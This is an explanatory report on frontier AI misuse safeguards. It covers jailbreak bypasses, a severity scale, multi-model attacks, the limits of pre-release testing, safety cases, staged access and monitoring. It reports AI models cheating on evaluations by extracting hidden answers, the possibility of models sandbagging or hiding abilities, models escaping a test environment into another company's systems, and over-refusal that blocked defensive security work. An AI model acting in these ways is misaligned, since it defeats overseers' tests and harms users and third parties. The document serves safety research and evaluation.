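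A wide margin also gives people more to bypass. With the lower cut-off, the service blocks 20,500 harmless requests a day, and anyone who gets one of them answered can truthfully report a bypass. A company with a wide margin may therefore receive more and earlier reports of bypasses than a careless rival, even though its product is safer. How quickly someone finds a first bypass means little unless we know what the classifier was blocking.

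This supports Anthropic's reading of the Amazon report, since the work in it looks like low-risk dual use. But Anthropic decides where the margin ends, so an official told in June that the researchers had only entered the margin would have had little to check that claim against.

The margin hinders legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but security workers reported that it refused basic defensive tasks, and the open letter called this a source of humour in their field. The refusals and handovers also kept several independent evaluators from fully testing the model, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

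The classifier that Anthropic added in June made this worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this work all day and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can switch to models with looser safeguards. Her objection is strongest where those models are about as good as Fable 5, and weaker where Fable 5 is much better, because there the margin denies attackers something they can't easily replace.

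Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless questions. It reports that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, blocked fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

### What "over 99% blocked" means

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks modified versions of that technique or new techniques. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them.

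Even for the original technique, the figure is a rate per attempt, and an attacker can try many times. Anthropic adds that attempts that get through may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This claim is more important than the percentage, because if it is true, the remaining 1% hardly matters.

The 99% figure is a poor measure of how much danger the new classifier removed. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests showed can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right that the Amazon researchers got nothing special, the classifier improved safety very little, because users can get the same help from Opus 4.8. If the government is right that the bypass could have led to Mythos-level abilities, the classifier did something useful, but the 99% figure doesn't show how well it works against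 the variations a serious attacker would try.

FAR.AI's later test offers some broader reassurance, since none of its prepared attacks was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to step in. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

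Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
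| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. The grader can raise that level, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others, but can't lower it. The grader scores capability gain first, and a zero there ends the process at CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the jailbreak is.

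Because of this first axis, a jailbreak's rating can change when other tools improve, even if the model behaves the same way. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would count as severe at that time, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

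This is an improvement on a threshold such as "the model must not find critical flaws", which would treat the two cases alike. The low score means that the jailbreak no longer helps attackers use Log4Shell, though they can still use it against machines that nobody has updated.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is correct, the bypass also scores zero on capability gain and is a CJS-0. If the government's account is correct, the score could be high. The scale alone can't settle the dispute, but it replaces an argument about whether a jailbreak is "serious" with a question that people can test. They can check whether an attacker could use the same technique to find flaws that available tools can't.

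A jailbreak can score zero on the discoverability axis because the person who found it is keeping it secret, even if others could easily find it themselves. The Amazon researchers found their bypass within two days of the launch, and keeping it private did not make it harder for others to discover.

It also matters who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, point out that developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models by unpublished rules and have a reason to be lenient. One developer may put a jailbreak in its top category while another considers it minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. In the Fable 5 case, an expert with no stake in protecting the product or justifying the shutdown could have tested the bypass on harder code.

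### Danger that rises in small steps

If every developer measures its jailbreaks against whatever is already available, the danger can grow a great deal without any of them reporting a large gain. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to develop a certain kind of attack, and a jailbreak of a new model cuts that to 80. The developer gives the jailbreak a low score because the gain is modest, and leaves the model on sale. The next model's jailbreak is then compared with 80 hours instead of 100. If jailbreaks of ten models in a row each cut the time by a fifth, the expert ends up needing only about 11 hours, even though each jailbreak received a low score.

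Developers can also end up citing each other's models to defend their own. Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 to show that the Fable 5 bypass added nothing. When someone bypasses OpenAI's next model, OpenAI can point to Fable 5. Both claims may be true, and neither company has to ask whether the level of risk they have reached together is acceptable.

A decision about a single model should still rest on a comparison with available tools, because taking Fable 5 offline prevents little harm if an attacker can do the same work with Kimi K2.7. But that comparison does not measure how much danger the industry as a whole has created. One remedy would be to score every jailbreak twice, against today's tools and against those available on a fixed date, such as January 2025. In the example, the tenth jailbreak would be a 20% gain on the first score and a ninefold gain on the second. A government could then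 act on the second score, ideally with a rule for all developers, since no single company caused the rise.

### Several models at once

An attacker can use different models for different parts of a task. For example, a task might have a difficult step that looks harmless and an easy step that is obviously malicious. Suppose a strong model with good safeguards completes the difficult step 80% of the time and always refuses the malicious one, while a weak model without safeguards completes the malicious step 70% of the time but the difficult one only 5%.

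| Models used | Difficult step | Malicious step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak model alone | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Both together | 80% | 70% | 56% |

If the steps are independent, the two models together succeed 16 times as often as the weak one alone. An evaluator who tested them separately would find that the strong model never completes the task and the weak one rarely does, so both could stay below a 5% threshold. Combining them also requires no jailbreak, because each model does only what it normally does.

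Anthropic's tests covered part of this problem. Its automated attacker was a version of Claude without refusal training, and it could break a task into smaller pieces for Fable 5, as a real attacker might. Anthropic also let bug bounty participants use other models, but it counted a jailbreak as valid only if the tested model did all the key intellectual work. That rule makes sense for testing Fable 5's safeguards, but it excludes attacks in which another model contributes an essential part.

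The severity scale has a similar gap. Graders can raise a jailbreak's level if combining it with other open findings makes it more dangerous, but the attacker in the example uses no jailbreak, so graders have nothing to grade. The strong model's developer would have to test its model alongside the best downloadable unguarded model to notice the problem. It would also have to repeat the test whenever a better unguarded model came out, even if its own model hadn't changed.

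## What evaluators can and cannot assert before release

A developer can't test its model against tools and attackers that don't exist yet, but it still has to decide whether to release the model and justify the decision. Its tests support some kinds of claims in that justification better than others.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | The model can exploit this software flaw | One genuine success |
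| A rate is below a limit | At most 3 in 10,000 answers to requests like last month's are harmful | About 10,000 independent tests on such requests, with no failures |
| A bypass took a certain effort | Six experts found a universal jailbreak in 30 hours | A record of who tried, with what help and for how long |
| Something can never happen | No user can bypass the safeguards | More than any set of tests can supply |

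When a model completes a test task, evaluators can conclude that it has the capability only if it didn't cheat and the grader made no mistake. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. Similarly, if red-teamers find no jailbreak in 30 hours, they may have missed one that takes ten minutes, so they can show that safeguards are weak much more easily than they can show that safeguards are strong.

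A claim that something can never happen covers every input, every user and every method anyone may invent later, but testers can try only some inputs, with the methods they have.

### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that "Model M cannot attack a company's network". A version it could defend might read:

We removed Model M's refusals and gave it ten attempts to attack each of five simulated company networks, with standard hacking tools and 50 million tokens per attempt. It completed none of the attacks, but the number of steps it completed was still rising when the token budget ran out.

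A reader can now see that a criminal with a larger budget might do better, a possibility that "cannot" had ruled out.

The same developer might say that "our safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons". It would be on firmer ground with this:

Twelve hired experts spent 600 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for biology requests. They found one after 210 hours, and we fixed it. They found no others in the remaining 390 hours, but we expect that more exist.

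By the rule of three, those last 390 hours exclude only rates above one jailbreak per 130 hours of similar work. The new wording is less comforting than the old, but other people can check and dispute it. Neither rewritten claim settles whether the developer should release the model.

### The argument that tests can't give an upper bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers shouldn't rely on tests as their main way of ensuring safety. Their main reason is that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have found them all.

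In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A model may also have most of the skills for a dangerous task and pick up the missing one from material in its prompt, which makes tests of separate skills hard to interpret.

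For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think the problem has a solution in principle. Attackers can only use abilities they can draw out of the model, so a test is good enough if the testers are better at drawing them out than any attacker. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model that refuses nothing and permission to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Even if the weights stay secure, testers can probably outdo an amateur but may not match a government.

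This solution fails for a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human has drawn out, or deliberately do badly on a test. Fine-tuning can sometimes force a model to show what it can do, but only where people have examples to train it on, and nobody has examples of attacks that humans haven't thought of. Testers can also tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching, but the model may behave well only because it recognised the test.

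The jump from 5% to 100% is larger than a careful evaluator should expect today, because testing now normally includes good scaffolds. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the jump, though. Barnett and Thiergart go too far in treating failed tests as nearly uninformative. A model that fails every task despite a large budget and a good scaffold, with a flat capability curve, is much more likely to lack the ability than one that fails after a brief attempt.

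### A proof that a bad prompt exists

A theorem gives a related result for behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. The proof treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

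- the model's weights stay fixed;
- α is greater than zero, however small;
- the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt;
- the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence from P₋ is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average log ratio of more than β.

Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

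(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt works by making the bad source a better explanation of the text so far. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as the bad source are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. Suppose that log 1/α is 20, so the bad source starts with a weight of about 2 in a billion, and that β is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148, so they are roughly even after four sentences and about 148 to 1 in favour of the bad source after five. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Training that made the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences to that.

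These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The researchers also tried the method on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to behave well. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. Within a few sentences, the original model began to behave badly, though only in mild ways, such as being disagreeable.

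The theorem is a good reason not to claim that refusal training has made a behaviour impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard a bypass is to find. The formula gives the length of a prompt, and even a five-sentence prompt can take months to find if nobody knows which sentences to write. In the Llama experiment, researchers avoided this search by training a badly behaved copy of the model they were attacking. An attacker who can do that has little need for a jailbreak, because the copy already behaves badly.

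The result also covers only the model itself, not the classifiers and account bans that protect a hosted product. The score applies to the next sentence, but help with a weapon would take many correct sentences. It is uncertain how well the two-source picture fits real models. A model has some chance of producing almost any text, but the theorem requires a source that stays bad after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave more realistic assumptions to later work.

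### Acceptable risk instead of proof

No developer could release a capable model if release required proof of safety. Regulators approve medicines without proof that they will harm nobody, and developers can ask for a similar standard. They would then have to show that the risk is acceptable by making a safety case, a structured argument with evidence and stated assumptions. Safety cases are already common in nuclear energy, aviation and rail.

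*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches such an argument for a model too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The developer first identifies the easiest ways the model could add to serious cyber risk, such as raising a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for those scenarios and shows that the model can't do them well enough to matter. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. At each step, the developer lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

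The template doesn't guarantee safety, and Goemans and colleagues say that some of its claims could be false. Nobody can design a test for an attack that no one has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring for new kinds of attack after release and revising the safety case. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the model if the case fails, so it needs a stronger case from the start. Tests can't determine how much risk is acceptable, because that is a value judgment that also depends on the model's benefits.

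This answers only part of Barnett and Thiergart's argument, the demand for proof. They also argue that a developer has little basis for judging how likely it is that its tests missed something, which it must do before calling a risk acceptable. For misuse, the developer can at least compare its testers with likely attackers. It has no such comparison for a model that might hide its abilities, so the objection remains strong in that case.

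### From red-team hours to expected harm

If a model has dangerous abilities, its developer needs to know whether the effort of getting past its safeguards would stop enough people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could work this out. It considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who need at least two weeks for a serious attempt.

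Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each member gets over time. The members should be more skilled than the novices, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the company. To keep the measurements steady, the developer tells members when it would have banned their accounts instead of banning them, and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

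The developer puts the results into a model of expected harm:

harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Safeguards add a delay to this calculation. A person who needs 40 answers reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded assistant, but only after the extra time it takes to get those answers past the safeguards.

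The developer calculates the harm with the guarded assistant, subtracts the harm that would occur without any assistant, and compares the difference with its threshold. The paper's formula for harm without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which is evidently a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for having no assistant.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one way to connect safeguard tests with release decisions. Without this or a similar method, a developer that learns experts need 30 hours to bypass its safeguards cannot tell whether 30 hours is enough.

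### A worked example

In this invented example, 64 people a year begin preparing a certain kind of attack. Half of those still preparing give up every two months. Anyone who finishes preparing has a 10% chance of success. The developer's threshold allows the assistant to add at most 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years.

The preparations take 16 months without an assistant and 4 months with an unguarded one. They require 40 harmful answers, and the red team needs an average of four working days to get each answer past the safeguards. That adds 160 working days, or about 8 months, spread evenly over the project.

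| Assistant | Months of preparation | People who finish, per year | Successful attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.25 | 0.025 | – |
| Unguarded | 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.575 |
| Guarded | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

The guarded assistant is well below the threshold. If twice as many people try, it adds 0.15 attacks a year, which is still below the threshold. The result is more sensitive to how long attackers need to get each answer. If they need two days instead of four, the preparations take 8 months, four people finish, and the assistant adds 0.375 attacks a year, almost twice the threshold.

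Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak and it keeps working. Getting the 40 answers takes almost no extra time, so the guarded assistant becomes about as dangerous as the unguarded one. It adds 1.575 attacks a year, 21 times the original estimate and nearly 8 times the threshold. The model and the number of people trying have not changed, and the red team measured its own effort correctly, but the favourable result depended on every attacker having to find their own way past the safeguards.

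A universal jailbreak can have much the same effect even if no one publishes it. If one attacker finds it in 30 hours and the developer never notices, the safeguards delay that attacker by less than a week instead of 8 months.

Fixing the published jailbreak after a month would limit the damage. In that month, an attacker could do work that would otherwise have taken three months, and so finish in 10 months instead of 12. Even if every attacker benefited this way, two people a year would finish, and the assistant would add 0.175 attacks, just under the threshold. With two such months, the figure could reach 0.375.

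### Estimating the risk again during use

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working while the model is in use, rather than basing their case on the measurement before release. The red team may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as an attacker would. When someone publishes a bypass, the red team needs less time to get past the safeguards, and the estimated risk rises. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month of learning that the risk is heading for the threshold.

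One study simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, using its own example inputs. Attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so the risk took three months to cross the threshold, and a response within one month was fast enough. That margin disappears if an attack takes days. The study leaves such fast threats, which include many kinds of hacking, as an open problem.

The inputs are also very uncertain. The developer can measure the red team's effort, but it has to ask experts to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. One doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same, since a published jailbreak might well encourage more people to try.

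Goemans and colleagues expressed the threshold in their 2024 template in words because they thought a number would look more rigorous than anyone could make it. That concern is fair for the final figure, but a calculation can still be useful even if nobody trusts its result to within a factor of ten, because it shows which inputs matter most. In the worked example, a developer would do better to spend its next month on detecting and fixing jailbreaks than on refining its guess about how many people would try.

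The written safety case also states its other assumptions as separate claims, including that the test requests are representative, that the red team is more capable than the novices, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. An outsider who doubts one of these claims can challenge it directly if the developer provides enough information.

### Outside evaluators' time and access

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators still get access only at the developer's discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch.

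Some evaluators get only a few days to test a model before release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published testing periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. In early 2026, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. Many companies don't publish their testing periods, so these may not be typical.

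Apollo's decision was sensible, since people could easily have taken reassurance from a hurried test that found nothing. More time would help, but it would delay the launch, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators tested.

In September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, a connection that lets software send the model requests. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policy. It also didn't try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Someone who knows only that METR tested the model before release might assume it had checked both.

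Even a carefully run test may not produce a usable number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
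|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgment is reasonable, but it rests partly on scores METR didn't measure itself.

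METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour too. But if a later model seems to behave better, it might just be better at hiding misbehaviour. METR says that finding out which is true requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

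Evaluators may also lack full control over what they publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text.

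Some developers have started giving evaluators much deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases in which evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't send requests to the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

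In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The team's first published findings under this closer access appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Readers still have to take much of it on trust. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

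## Staged access, monitoring and withdrawal

Staged access lets a developer expand use of a model gradually, from a few testers to the general public. The developer opens the model to one group at a time, each larger and less carefully chosen than the last, and checks its safety thresholds again at every stage.

Staged access lets a failure show up while the model still has few users. Suppose a coding assistant wipes a customer's database once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching this. If the developer then releases the assistant directly to the public, and it handles 100 million tasks a year, the developer can expect about 1,000 wiped databases in the first year. If the developer first gives access to a smaller group that uses the assistant for a million tasks, it can expect about ten, and it can repair the fault before anyone else gets access.

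Staged access works only if somebody notices the damage and early users behave much like later ones. The second condition is hard to meet when the danger comes from attackers, because developers pick early users they trust.

### Approved partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but released it only through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* adds that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and that Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

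The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). No evaluator could have run a test like that, because it took many teams of engineers working on their own code. The partners could also find flaws faster than anyone could check, report and fix them, a problem that capability tests don't measure. Attackers can still use a known flaw until it is fixed, so the danger of a wider release depended partly on how far the repairs had progressed.

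The partners were a poor stand-in for hostile strangers. Anthropic knew who the partners were, and they wanted to protect their own software. The about 150 organisations that joined in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. None had an obvious reason to disguise a request or test whether the model would help with ransomware. Their work also couldn't test the safeguards for a public release, because those safeguards weren't ready.

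On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, so on June 2 it may have meant only that the work was unfinished. Still, outsiders couldn't tell which result had changed its assessment that week.

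### One model in two forms

When Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began to stage access by subject as well as by user.

| Date in 2026 | Available to everyone | Available to approved users |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | – | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| June 2 | – | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more |
| June 9 | Fable 5, with almost all biology and much cybersecurity work blocked | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
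| August 7 | Fable 5, with fewer biology questions blocked | Mythos 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may find software flaws but not write exploits | Mythos 5.1, through verification programmes |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, through expanded verification programmes |

Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests at first because its classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

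Public use helps a developer learn how often safeguards block harmless work, because frustrated users complain. It provides much less information about dangerous requests that get through, because users who receive help with a weapon don't report it. A developer that relies on user feedback will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful and professional research requests, but it didn't publish a miss rate. Red-team results for the old classifier can't substitute for one, because the new classifier lets more through.

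Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms, partly because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic also had outside groups attack the new safeguards and found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, the top level on its scale. This doesn't rule out a jailbreak one level down.

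### Monitoring

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who splits a project across many. To catch this, a developer needs to keep records and search them for patterns. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on the model and on models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

Those customers objected, and Anthropic changed the arrangement with Fable 5.1. Under the new system, business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. That should work well when a criminal has taken over an employee's account, but less well when the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no stored records, so there was nothing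 to search for signs of a slow attack.

Even with complete records, rare misuse is hard to pick out. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to attackers, and a monitor flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts will belong to an attacker. Reviewers can work through the list, but a quick hacking attack may be over before they reach the right account.

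### Bounties and repair

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Unlike participants in the public bounty before launch, these researchers could attack the product the public was using. Anthropic also began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

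A bounty won't draw reports from people who would rather use a jailbreak or sell it. If a month passes without a serious report, the safeguards may be holding, or the people who have beaten them may be keeping quiet. Monitoring can help distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to run it alongside a bounty.

Repairs take time too. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train the classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start on temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, so even an immediate response would come too late to prevent all the harm.

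### Withdrawal

If a developer can't repair a hosted model quickly enough, it can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but it can't withdraw published weights because other people already hold copies.

Even when a model is hosted, withdrawing it doesn't erase an exploit it has already written or repair a network that someone has already broken into. Rivals may also have used the model's answers to train a model of their own, a practice known as distillation, and that copy would still work after the original was switched off. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and that others could then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to try to detect distillation, and Fable 5.1 blocks one common technique.

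Withdrawal also takes the model away from defenders. During the June suspension, organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access for two weeks or more.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Limiting access to a model does little good if people can easily build their own version. This matters for biological AI tools, some of which developers keep private to prevent misuse or protect their business. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiers of access for such tools. Controlled access keeps out some malicious users and helps the developer oversee the remaining users.

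In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether coding agents could get around these controls. The researchers asked four agents to rebuild three tools from published descriptions. The first was an unnamed closed-source tool for designing molecules. The second, ProteinMPNN, chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. The third, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures, and the researchers tested only its simplest function.

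Each agent got either the paper's abstract or the whole paper, along with training data, one graphics chip and 12 hours, but no internet access. The agents made three attempts under each condition, and the researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure. A score of 100% means the rebuilt tool did as well as the original.

| Average score with the full paper | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
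|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (by lookup) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Average cost per attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

The ProteinMPNN result is impressive because Opus 5 did better than the original training code, which reached only 89% under the same limits on time and hardware. But the agent had worked towards this one measure, so scores above 100% don't mean that it built a better tool overall.

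No agent convincingly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high scores by returning known protein structures from a stored table instead of generating new ones. Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempt, but its proteins lacked a common structural element found in nearly all of the original tool's proteins. The 12-hour limit may be as responsible for the failures as the agents are, because the original code scored zero under the same limit.

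Withholding most of a paper gave little protection. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full text. On the molecule designer, the full text made no useful difference. But some agents may have remembered the work from their training. An AI judge found signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts and 3 of the 24 molecule designer attempts.

The study is a weaker test of access controls than these scores suggest. Only one of the three tools is closed-source, and it is the simplest. Its main measure is the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, which doesn't indicate whether they would be useful or dangerous. The researchers also supplied the data, which an attacker might find much harder to get than the code. Although the results show that a developer can't count on secret code to protect a simple tool, they don't establish that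 anyone can rebuild a dangerous one for $20.

A small GovAI case study found something similar for a safeguard that relies on leaving data out of training. Over a weekend in March 2026, an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude Code to train Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had left out. The work cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Evo 2 became better at predicting those viruses, but its improvement on a small set of others wasn't statistically significant. The engineer also worked from training code that was already published.

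Both results make access to data more important. GovAI recommends controls on the most dangerous new datasets, identity checks for users of powerful tools, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker would need no matter how good the software was. Refusals by coding agents can also help. Claude Fable 5 refused the rebuilding task, but an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead, since its weights are public. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and biological tools may have abilities together that neither shows alone, so developers also need to test the combination.

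### Danger before the first stage

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, disputes the assumption behind staged release that a model does little harm while few people can use it. Someone could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse a powerful model. A model with harmful goals of its own could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training or internal use. A test just before public release comes too late for any of these.

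Two later incidents, both unrelated to public release, have strengthened METR's case. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026 when the model acted against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment.

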